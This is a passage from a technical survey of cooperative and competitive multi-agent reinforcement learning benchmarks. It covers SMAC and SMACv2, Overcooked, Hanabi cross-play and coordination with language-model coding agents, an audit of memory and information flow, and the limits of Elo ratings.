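- Train each method ten times on each map. Allow 2 million steps for off-policy methods such as QMIX, which reuse old experience, and 20 million for on-policy methods, which learn only from fresh experience.
- Every 10,000 steps, pause training and play 32 test battles. At the end, play 320 with the best team policy found.
- Report both the return and the win rate, and rescale each return G on a map as (G − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where the lowest and highest are taken over all the methods compared.
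- Summarise the maps by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, and give a 95 per cent confidence interval.
- Publish the code, settings and raw results.

They also wanted each environment's designers to set compulsory maps and urged researchers to use more than one environment. A drawback of the rescaling is that adding one very weak method pushes all the others together near 1. But the protocol would make it much harder to get a good result by luck or by choosing favorable maps. It can't reveal a flaw in the game itself, so researchers could follow every step on SMAC without finding out whether their agents use what they see.

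### Why a fixed sequence can be enough

Suppose a battle always starts in the same state, its rules involve no chance, and every agent's policy is deterministic. The agents then get the same first observations every time and make the same first moves, which lead to the same second state, and so on to the end of the battle. A table listing each agent's action at each step would therefore reproduce the battle exactly. For five agents and 60 steps, the table would have 300 entries.

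The table would work as well as the policy it came from, and a Dec-POMDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. So in such a game, the best open-loop policy does as well as any policy that uses observations. The built-in AI doesn't change this, because a script that always responds to the same moves in the same way is effectively part of the rules.

SMAC comes close to this situation because each map always has the same units in the same starting positions. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in their paper *SMACv2*, tested how close by comparing agents trained with only the time step and their own identity as inputs to agents that also received the usual observations. They used QMIX and MAPPO, a method that adjusts each agent's action probabilities using a central estimate of the team's prospects. The central part of each method still had the full state during training. They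 tried QMIX only on the maps that MAPPO had not completely solved without observations.

| Learning team | Enemy team | Best result without observations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | as good as with observations |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | as good as with observations |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | as good as with observations |
| 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same | as good as with observations |
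| 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | good |
| 8 Marines | 9 Marines | good |
| 27 Marines | 30 Marines | good |
| 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | good |
| 5 Marines | 6 Marines | no good policy |
| 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | no good policy |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | no good policy |
| 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings (corridor) | no good policy |

The open-loop approach failed completely on only four maps. The enemy has more units on all four, which may explain the failures, since even a small departure from the plan could make an outnumbered team lose. But the approach didn't fail on every map where its team was outnumbered, and it also did well on some of the maps that had been hardest for the original methods.

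The agents in this test could still tell when an enemy was within range. SMAC gives each agent a list of the actions it can currently take, which includes attacking an enemy only when that enemy is within range, and Ellis and colleagues left this list in place. The list is unlikely to explain the result on its own, though, because open-loop policies fail on their repaired benchmark, which also provides it.

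*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) went further and withheld even the time step from agents. In one of its games, four agents each choose an action and try to predict the others' actions. Agents with no observations scored 8.9 to 9.2, compared with 9.6 to 10.0 for agents that had them, because the agents settled on a convention during training. When two of the four were replaced by partners with fixed habits, every version scored below 5. The researchers then trained new agents alongside partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Blind agents failed, but agents with memory learned to observe and predict their partners, so the learning methods could use observations when the game required them.

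### Predicting the value with everything hidden

In their second test, Ellis and colleagues examined what QMIX had learned. For each map, they recorded trained QMIX teams playing 8,192 battles for training and 4,096 for evaluation. They then trained a new network to predict the teams' Q_tot at each step, with selected features of the observations and the state set to zero. When every feature was hidden, the network could base its predictions only on how far the battle had progressed.

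Its error was still small, at 5 to 10 per cent of the average value for most of a battle, with a peak of about 15 per cent. Knowing the time was nearly enough to know how well the team was doing. Since every agent knows the time, all of them could in principle follow the same central plan, and the task would not be truly decentralised.

Some of this predictability would occur in any battle, because less reward remains to be won as the battle goes on, so it helps to compare the error with everything hidden to the error with nothing hidden. Hiding everything raised the error by at most 7 per cent of the average value on the SMAC maps, and by at least 12 per cent on the repaired maps.

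### Random armies and unseen enemies

Ellis and colleagues called their repaired benchmark SMACv2. It uses procedural generation to create a new battle each time, with three main changes.

First, the units vary. In a Terran battle with five units a side, for instance, each unit has a 45 per cent chance of being a Marine, 45 per cent a Marauder and 10 per cent a Medivac, according to the settings in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). When the armies are the same size, both sides get the same types. Starting positions are also random. The armies either face each other as mirror images, or the learning team starts in the centre with enemies on the diagonals around it. Finally, SMACv2 restores the different sight and attack ranges that unit types have in StarCraft, with a minimum attack range of 2.

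An agent no longer knows in advance what kind of unit it will be or where it will start, and the open-loop policy failed on every map. Ordinary methods also did worse on the new maps. After 10 million training steps, QMIX and MAPPO won a moderate share of battles between equal armies but very few when 20 units faced 23. MAPPO did no better than a version whose agents learned without the central state, so centralised training seems to have contributed little. However, each result comes from only three training runs, and Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten.

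Random armies force agents to use their own observations, but don't necessarily force them to rely on what their teammates observe. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful when one agent observes something that matters to another agent's present or future choice, and the other agent neither knows it nor can work it out from its own observations. For example, a Marine behind a hill might see an enemy with almost no health left. The partial observability is meaningful if a teammate could finish the enemy off but can't see it, and not meaningful if the teammate can also see the enemy or would choose the same target anyway.

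SMAC agents have little hidden from them, since units start close together and can see further than they can shoot. The new-style maps randomize teams and starting positions, but this may not add much. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested a re-implementation of the game and detected a role for teammates' private information on two-thirds of the maps in both the old and new styles.

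Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder option, the extended partial observability challenge. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it normally. Each teammate has a probability p of being able to see that enemy for the rest of the battle, and otherwise can't see it even at close range. The recommended setting is p = 0. Six agents fight five enemies. The agents no longer get the list of available actions, because hiding enemies had made little difference when they had it.

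The learning teams won nearly every battle in several cases when p = 1, but they struggled to reach even modest win rates when p = 0 and did hardly better when p = 0.5. These settings differ only in who can see each enemy, so the comparison is good evidence that the difficulty comes from private information.

### How the game can favour a method

Predictable battles may also have made some methods look better than they are. QMIX learns the team's value from the full state, which the agents won't have when they act. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) uses a classic problem with two agents, two doors and a tiger to show what can go wrong.

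The agents can listen for the tiger, losing 1 point each, and each hears it on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. They gain 20 points if both open the door without the tiger and lose 50 if both open the other. Suppose the tiger is on the right, and one agent has heard it on the left and the other on the right. An estimate based on the true state gives opening the left door a value of 20. But the two reports cancel out, so the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and the expected value of both agents opening the same door is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 50 = −15. Listening again is better because it loses only 2 points in total.

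When the start is fixed and the observations are exact, such an estimate can leave out much less. Phan and colleagues suspect that this is one reason these methods succeed on SMAC. Their version, MessySMAC, adds noise to the observations and varies the starting states more. Their method, which learns from the agents' memories instead of the true state, was competitive on the original maps and better than the other methods on the noisy ones.

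### StarCraft results in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers have adopted SMACv2 without giving up the old maps. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) uses three new maps, plus five old ones to keep its scores comparable with earlier work. One of the old maps is the battle between two teams that each have 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots, where agents without observations had done as well as agents with them.

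*MAGIC* (2026) compares six methods on five old maps and one new one, with five training runs each. The method it proposes, also called MAGIC, has the highest win rate on every map.

| Map | Lowest win rate | Highest win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 89.3% | 97.8% | 8.5 |
| 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders and 7 Marines against a larger team | 72.1% | 87.3% | 15.2 |
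| 5 Marines against 6 | 78.5% | 95.6% | 17.1 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 58.6% | 85.2% | 26.6 |
| Corridor | 48.2% | 83.4% | 35.2 |
| SMACv2, 5 Protoss units on each side | 36.8% | 66.5% | 29.7 |

Some of the old maps are still informative. Corridor separates these methods even more than the new map does, and it is one of the four on which open-loop policies failed. On the map with the smallest difference between methods, open-loop policies did as well as full policies. Those four maps would be a reasonable choice for someone who had to keep a few old ones.

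Differences between training runs remain a problem. On the map with the Medivac, MAPPO won 81.4 per cent of battles in *MAGIC* but 71.7 per cent in *GRASP* (2026). *GRASP* proposes a method that averaged 78.3 per cent on another old map, with a standard deviation of 36 points over three runs. Those figures would roughly fit two runs that won nearly every battle and one that won just over a third.

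SMACv2 still leaves room for improvement. In *MASTARS* (2026), the QMIX teams used to collect examples of play on it did not come close to winning every battle. High scores on the old maps also don't always carry over to SMACv2. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports its method's weaker results on SMACv2 as a limitation, although the method had far less training there than its rivals.

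The choice of score also affects how methods compare. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a new method earned slightly higher returns than QMIX on SMACv2 but had a similar win rate. It argues that return is the better measure because agents learn to maximise it. Return is a fair way to judge the algorithm, but win rate is still the score to use for judging whether the team can win battles.

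### Do researchers use more environments now?

Some papers test on other environments as well as StarCraft. *LLM-Guided Communication* uses four environments: two based on StarCraft, a football game and a game about gathering food. *GRASP* adds football to the two StarCraft benchmarks, and *MAGIC* adds the particle environment. These examples can't show how common the practice has become. Counting SMAC and SMACv2 as two environments also makes the tests look more varied than they are.

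Others have added maps instead. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) uses nearly 20 StarCraft maps and presents this as an advance on earlier papers, which it says used 4 to 11. Using more maps makes it harder to select favourable ones, but it doesn't fix a flaw that most of the maps share.

There is some direct evidence that success on StarCraft can be misleading. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested 11 methods on cooperative tasks with no enemy team, such as moving shelves in a warehouse or pushing a box too heavy for one agent. They list three of the methods as previously evaluated only on SMAC. Many methods that had led on SMAC or the football game did worse than standard ones. This fits environment overfitting,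 though the new tasks also require different skills, such as searching together for a rare reward.

Long training times used to be a good reason to test on little besides StarCraft battles. Samvelyan and colleagues needed 8 to 16 hours for one training run, so ten runs on each of their 14 maps would take 1,120 to 2,240 hours for a single method. *How much can change in a year?* (2023) warns that SMACv2 can also require too much compute for the recommended number of runs. *JaxMARL* (2023) introduces SMAX, an approximate copy of the battles that doesn't need the StarCraft software. Training on SMAX is 40,000 times faster when many runs share one graphics processor, which leaves time to test the same method on other games.

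## Overcooked and Hanabi: what cooperative games require

Agents that train together can win a StarCraft battle by following a plan they settled on in training, but a new teammate doesn't know the plan. Researchers who want agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, including people, have mostly used two other common-payoff games, Overcooked and Hanabi.

### A shared kitchen and a hidden hand

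Overcooked is a video game about cooking under time pressure. In the research version, which Carroll and colleagues introduced in 2019, two cooks move around a small grid with onions, plates, pots, counters and a delivery station. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for a reward.

Researchers chose Overcooked because it requires partners to divide work and time their movements. The five standard layouts differ in how much the cooks depend on each other. In Cramped Room, either cook can do every step, and the main difficulty is keeping out of the other's way. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, so one has to pass onions and plates to the other.

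Hanabi is a card game about inference. The players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they place, up to 25. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's hand except their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. The team loses one of its three lives whenever someone plays a card out of order.

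Suppose the red stack in Hanabi has reached 2 and your partner tells you that one of your cards is red. Literally, the hint means only that the card is red. But hints are scarce and your partner can see the card, so it is probably the red 3 and you should play it. Tessera and colleagues (2025) describe the game's core challenge as working out why a partner gave a particular hint.

### Why a high self-play score can mislead

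*“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to explain why agents that do very well in self-play can be terrible partners for anyone else. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing.

An agent that trains with a copy of itself soon settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1 every time. An agent that somebody else trains does the same, but probably settles on a different lever. Because the nine levers are interchangeable, two such agents match about one time in nine when paired and average 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is worth less, but it is the only one that stands out, so two separately trained agents that both choose it for that reason score 0.9 every time. A training method that maximizes the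 self-play score will never choose that lever.

Cross-play means testing an agent with partners it was not trained with. The usual procedure is to train the same method several times from different random starting points, known as seeds, and then mix the partners. Let J(i, j) be the average return when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. With S runs,

self-play score = (1/S) Σᵢ J(i, i)

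cross-play score = (1/(S(S − 1))) Σ J(i, j), summed over all i ≠ j

If three runs of the lever game settle on levers 2, 2 and 7, the self-play score is 1. Only two of the six pairings between different runs match, so the cross-play score is 0.33. Agents that always pull the 0.9 lever score 0.9 on both measures.

Mixing seeds is an easier substitute for testing whether agents from independent teams can cooperate. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, evaluated this substitute in Yokai, a cooperative card game. They wrote 22 versions of one training method, varying details that independent programmers might choose differently, and trained eight seeds of each. They dropped half the versions for playing too badly even with their own partners. Among the remaining 11, agents from the same version scored 4.89 together, and agents from different versions scored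 4.85. This supports the usual procedure, though only for one method in one game.

### Hanabi with unfamiliar partners

Hu and colleagues found the lever problem on a large scale in Hanabi. They trained 12 agents separately with a leading self-play method called SAD. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with agents from other training runs. One agent would hint a colour to mean "discard your first card", and a partner from another run would take the same hint to mean "play your second card".

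Their remedy, other-play, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. In every training game, each player sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so agents can't learn to use a hint about red to mean something unrelated to red. The equivalent in the lever game is to shuffle the nine identical levers separately for each player, which makes the 0.9 lever the best choice.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
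|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD, also trained to predict which of its own cards it can play | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three combined | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a researcher who looked only at them would not know that one method was useless with new partners.

Agents trained with other-play can still develop private codes. One used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and relabelling the colours doesn't change this code because it treats them all the same. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) also shows that other-play is not always optimal. Two incompatible solutions may do equally well under relabelling, so separate training runs can pick different ones.

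Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks. The self-play agent had done well in cross-play, scoring 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed, but its score fell by more than half with people. Hu and colleagues treat good cross-play as necessary for playing with people, but this result suggests it is far from sufficient.

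Later work makes the difference much clearer. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides bots that learned by imitating more than 100,000 human games, so researchers can test agents with human-like partners without recruiting people. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) used these bots and another that follows conventions written by a community of Hanabi players.

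One study compared trained neural networks with coding agents. Each coding agent was a language model that wrote a policy as a computer program, tested the program in self-play and revised it for up to two hours. The finished program then played without the model's help. Some of the coding agents also received a text explaining the players' conventions.

| Two-player Hanabi agent | Own partner | Other runs of the same method | Bots that imitate human games | Bot that follows written conventions |
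|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with a bonus for random actions | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Network trained by off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network trained to stay close to a program by GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

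The bonus in the first row discourages agents from committing to arbitrary signals. Off-belief learning makes an agent interpret its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed reference policy, so it can't read secret meanings into them. With these methods, Hanabi is nearly saturated as a test of cross-play between agents from different training runs of the same method. Both methods still fail badly with a partner that plays by human conventions.

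The method in the last row combines the advantages of both. It adds a penalty to ordinary self-play whenever the network departs from the program's choices. Paired with the convention-following bot, it scored higher than the 21.05 the bot scores when paired with itself.

Some of the language models' advantage comes from what they have read. The four models that Chirra and colleagues tested earned 83 to 89 per cent of the available points when asked to recall the conventions without the text, which probably helps to explain how Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 without instructions. Using learned conventions is a good way to cooperate with people, who also read about them before they play. The lever game isolates a different skill, finding a common strategy with no shared background.

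### Unfamiliar kitchens

Agents trained in self-play also do poorly with new partners in Overcooked, and for some years researchers took this as evidence that the game tests coordination. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) suspected that the agents fail for a simpler reason: they face situations they never met in training, for example when a new partner leaves a plate on an unusual counter or arrives a moment late.

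Gessler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights one of two bulbs depending on the animal. Odd-numbered bulbs always mean one animal and even-numbered bulbs the other, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice presses, and the players don't need to agree on a convention. Yet when they trained ten pairs in self-play, each Bob learned only the bulbs his own Alice used and failed with the other Alices. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random got a perfect score with all of them.

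To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked was of this kind, they let their agents play with each other and saved every tenth state. They then started training episodes from those saved states, still training each agent only with the partner from its own run, and repeated the process ten times.

| Layout | Ordinary training: own partner | Ordinary training: new partners | With saved states: own partner | With saved states: new partners |
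|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the layouts never had a problem. In the other three, scores with new partners rose by 55 to 102 points, and no pairing failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failures came from unfamiliar states rather than clashing conventions, and that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners.

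The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where the gap between scores with an agent's own partners and with new ones almost disappeared. In Coordination Ring, the gap fell only from 118 points to 71. The saved states came from the other agents' games, so each agent may also have learned something from them about how the others play. Conventions may therefore still matter a little in the larger kitchens, but an agent with a good cross-play score in Overcooked may simply have seen more kitchens.

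The difficulty of these layouts also depends on the rewards used in training. None of the 11 cooperative methods that Papadopoulos and colleagues compared learned to do anything useful in Coordination Ring, even after 100 million steps, but Gessler and colleagues' agents scored over 200 there. One likely reason is that Papadopoulos and colleagues used sparse rewards, while researchers often give extra rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, until the agents have learned the basics.

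### Hidden recipes in OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 so that the cooks would have information to share. The new game has several ingredients and picks a recipe at random at the start of each episode. A sign in the kitchen shows the recipe, but each cook can see only a limited distance, so often just one of them can read it. The cooks can lose points for a wrong dish, and their starting positions can vary.

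The layouts come in three kinds, each with a simple and a larger version. In Grounded Coordination, the cook who sees the sign can give up some reward to press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook. The Test-Time Protocol layouts have no such button, but the cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can try out signals and keep one that works. Demo Cook has neither the button nor the feedback, so one cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot.

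Grounded Coordination is a longer version of the puzzle Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob gains 10 points for guessing which it is or loses 10 for guessing wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Partners who have practised together will use the light and score 10. Strangers don't know whether "on" means cat or dog, so they should remove the wall for a guaranteed 5 points, which is equivalent to choosing the 0.9 lever.

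Gessler and colleagues tested ordinary self-play, self-play with saved states, other-play and fictitious co-play. Fictitious co-play trains an agent to cooperate with self-play agents and their earlier versions. The last column below gives the scores of Chirra and colleagues' coding agents using Claude Fable 5.1.

| Layout | Self-play: own partner | Self-play: new partners | Best of the four 2025 methods: new partners | Claude Fable 5.1: new partners |
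|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 6 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | 6 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 218 |

Agents trained in self-play used private signals, such as an ingredient left on the middle counter. A partner who didn't know the signal would stand still or repeatedly deliver the wrong soup. Saved states helped a lot only in the simple Demo Cook layout, where they raised the score with new partners from 36 to 112. In the ring they made no difference (−12 without them, −16 with). The new layouts therefore test something besides familiarity with the kitchen.

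In 2025, Gessler and colleagues expected these layouts to require fundamentally new methods for adapting to a partner during play. Within two years, programs written by general-purpose language models had the highest cross-play scores on all six. These programs adapt during play, for instance by detecting when a partner departs from a convention and setting up a new one. Programs written by different models also worked well together.

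Language models had recently been poor at much easier problems, so the speed of the change is striking. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on Cat and Dog. In one game, Gemini as Alice turned on the light to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 as Bob took it to mean "dog", each treating its own reading as the natural one. GPT-5.2 usually paid for the wall when it played Alice, but several other models turned on the light whichever animal they saw. The coding agents in that study had to write their program in one go, while those in the later study used newer models and could run and revise their programs. Chirra and colleagues found that revision mattered for reliably good results.

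The table's comparison is not entirely fair to the older methods, because the language models received written rules and an instruction to cooperate with unknown partners, while the networks learned only from play. The models may also have read about the benchmark. But GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts and still beat all four older methods on each of them, and the models' programs also cooperated well on two new layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the scores. On OvercookedV2, the strongest models now score about as well with new partners as with old ones, though weaker models still score lower.

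### An audit of 37 cooperative scenarios

Cross-play measures how well agents work with partners they didn't train with, but not what a game made them learn. A Dec-POMDP is supposed to be hard because agents must remember what they have seen and act on information spread across the team. In their 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues checked whether agents trained on popular benchmarks did either.

They covered 37 scenarios and trained each agent with ten random seeds. They used two standard algorithms: MAPPO, also used in the StarCraft tests, and IPPO, in which each agent learns separately, without MAPPO's central estimate. They trained a version of each algorithm with memory and a reactive version that chose its action from the current observation alone. They used only IPPO in the original Overcooked, where agents can observe everything.

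To test whether memory helps, they compared the average return J of matched runs:

Δ = J(with memory) − J(without memory)

Memory counts as useful if Δ is reliably above zero and the agent's actions can be predicted better from its history and current observation together than from the current observation alone. Actions depended on history to some degree in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised the return in only 16.

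A second measure concerns private information. Suppose an analyst is trying to predict agent j's next action aⱼ and already knows j's history hⱼ and current observation oⱼ. Private information flow is the amount by which agent i's history and observation improve that prediction:

PIF(i → j) = I(hᵢ, oᵢ ; aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ)

I(X ; Y | Z) is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. Tessera and colleagues divide it by the uncertainty about Y when only Z is known. If j's own record leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its action and adding i's record reduces that to 0.8 bits, the result is 0.2.

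The last two measures are synchronous and temporal coordination. Agents coordinate synchronously when one agent's action helps predict another's at the same moment, even after accounting for what both can see. Two agents that always head for different targets, for example, would show synchronous coordination. Agents coordinate temporally when one agent's past helps predict another's next action beyond what the second agent's own past predicts.

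These quantities are rarely exactly zero in a finite sample. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled the actions within each episode, which destroys any real connection, and counted a property as present if the unshuffled figure was higher than the shuffled average for at least one agent under one training set-up. This rule is generous, so some scenarios may have passed by luck.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Teammates' information matters | Synchronous coordination | Temporal coordination |
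|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent particle environment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, old-style maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, new-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

In MaBrax, several agents each control part of a robot's body. Memory adds little, probably because the current position and speed of the joints are enough to decide how to move them. In one task with a four-legged robot, agents with memory did much worse than those without it.

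The results for Overcooked fit what its designers intended. Both cooks see everything in the five original layouts, and teammates' private information mattered in one of them. It mattered in nine of the 11 layouts in the second version, which hides the recipe.

Memory didn't help in any OvercookedV2 layout, which is more surprising, because a cook who has read the sign and walked away should need to remember what it showed. But agents trained together can leave an ingredient on a counter as a reminder. They also don't need to work out a signal during play, because they settled on one in training. A cook with a new partner would have to remember which signals had led to a correct delivery, but the audit didn't test agents with new partners.

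### What a narrow channel changes

Only the multi-agent particle environment met every criterion in every scenario, although its moving dots look much simpler than a StarCraft battle or a game of Hanabi. Tessera and colleagues used MAPPO agents with memory to examine three of its tasks more closely. The tasks differ in how the agents get the information they need.

In Simple Reference, two agents each have a target that only the other one knows. They can send each other messages through a wide channel at every step, so the information can always be sent again. The agents became mostly reactive. After accounting for their current observations, their histories explained only about 6 per cent of the remaining uncertainty about their actions.

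In Speaker–Listener, one agent knows the target but can't move, and the other can move but doesn't know the target. The channel between them is less than a third as wide as in Simple Reference. The speaker's past influenced the listener's actions more than a partner's past did in either of the other two tasks. Memory raised the return by 14.8 points, compared with 6.5 in Simple Reference.

In Simple Spread, the agents have to cover different landmarks without exchanging messages, so each has to judge from the others' movements which landmarks they are heading for. This task had the highest figures for use of history and for private information.

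The same algorithm thus learned three different ways of coordinating, which Tessera and colleagues attribute mainly to information bottlenecks. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in who can move and what the agents have to do. Narrowing the information channel step by step within a single task would be a cleaner test. For game designers, the finding suggests making important information reach an agent only once, or only through a partner.

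Even these simple tasks can reveal differences between learning methods. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' comparison, QPLEX scored best of 11 methods on Simple Spread with four agents and worst with eight. Testing only one team size could have led a researcher to conclude that QPLEX was either the best method or the worst.

### What the audit can't tell us

All these measures describe what IPPO and MAPPO learned, and a game may reward abilities that neither algorithm acquired. The clearest case is Hanabi, where adding memory raised the score by 0.28 points. The gain was not statistically significant, so the audit lists Hanabi as a game where memory doesn't help. Tessera and colleagues attribute this result to the algorithms' failure to use memory well. A stronger method might well benefit from remembering who gave which hint and when.

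The result also depends on what the software shows the player. In the 2025 study, agents without memory again matched those with it, but the observations included the whole discard pile, some of which a person at the table would have to remember. Tessera and colleagues note that different observations might make memory necessary, so their result applies to this version of Hanabi, not to the card game in general.

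Hanabi also fails the test for private information, which is odd because players can see their partner's cards but not their own. The definition of the measure may explain this. An agent acts only on its own history and current observation, so once an analyst knows both exactly, a teammate's knowledge can't improve the prediction of its action. Hints matter a great deal in Hanabi, but once a partner hears one, it becomes part of that partner's own history and the measure no longer counts it as private information.

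Strictly, then, the measure should be zero in every game. Positive values must come from approximations, such as compressing histories and estimating probabilities from limited samples. The contrast between the two versions of Overcooked suggests that these values may still be a rough sign that teammates' knowledge matters, but they are too indirect to settle whether a particular game needs private information. A more convincing test is to hide the information and see whether the score falls, as Ellis and colleagues did with unseen enemies in StarCraft.

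The StarCraft rows also need care because the audit used SMAX, the fast approximate copy, instead of the original game. Memory helped on all 12 SMAX maps. Earlier agents did well on many of the original maps without observing the battle, but they knew how much time had passed. An agent with memory can work this out by counting steps, and that is all it needs to follow a fixed plan. A benefit from memory is not enough to show that agents are reasoning about what they can't see.

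## Chess, Go and rock-paper-scissors: ranking players when strategies form cycles

Researchers usually sum up an agent's results in competitive games with a single rating, which can mislead when strategies form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one program always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. If they all meet equally often, each wins half its matches and all three get the same rating. Equal ratings imply that either program has a 50% chance of winning a match, even though the same program wins every time a given pair meets.

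A game is non-transitive when players can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A transitive game has no such cycles, so a player who beats B also beats everyone B beats.

### What a single rating assumes

The Elo system, best known from chess, is a Bradley–Terry rating with this formula for the win probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_A − r_B)/400))

A rating gap of 191 points gives A a 75 per cent chance of beating B, or odds of 3 to 1. Because gaps add up, odds multiply. If A has odds of 3 to 1 against B, and B has the same odds against C, then A must have odds of 9 to 1 against C, which is a 90 per cent chance.

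Results can break this rule without forming a cycle, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of Elo*. Suppose A wins 55 per cent of its games against both B and C, while B wins 95 per cent against C. A is favoured against both opponents. But if every pair plays equally often, B wins 70 per cent of its games overall and A only 55, so B gets the higher rating. Bertrand and colleagues therefore give each player a second number, which measures how consistently the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones.

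When strategies form cycles, the ratings can depend heavily on how often each pair plays. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75 per cent of the time. If every pair plays equally often, all three ratings are equal. If A and C never meet, A settles 191 points above B, and B settles 191 above C. The ratings then imply that A has a 90 per cent chance of beating C, when the true chance is 25 per cent. If A and B never meet instead, the order becomes B, C, A.

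Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that the schedule of who plays whom can change the final ratings whenever the true win probabilities don't fit the Elo formula exactly. They also prove that under any fixed schedule that links all the players, the ratings settle around a single set of values. Stable ratings can therefore still depend on the schedule, and playing more games on the same schedule doesn't fix this because the error doesn't come from chance.

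Other ranking methods have the same problem. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (Klimenko, 2015) considers rankings based on players' average results against a reference group. If the players' results contain a cycle, the order of at least two of them depends on the choice of group.

### Skill and style in one game

Few people use a single round of rock-paper-scissors to compare skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the games people enjoy combine two features. Players improve with practice and start to beat those who practise less, which requires a strong transitive dimension. Players of similar skill also have different styles, and some styles counter others, which produces cycles.

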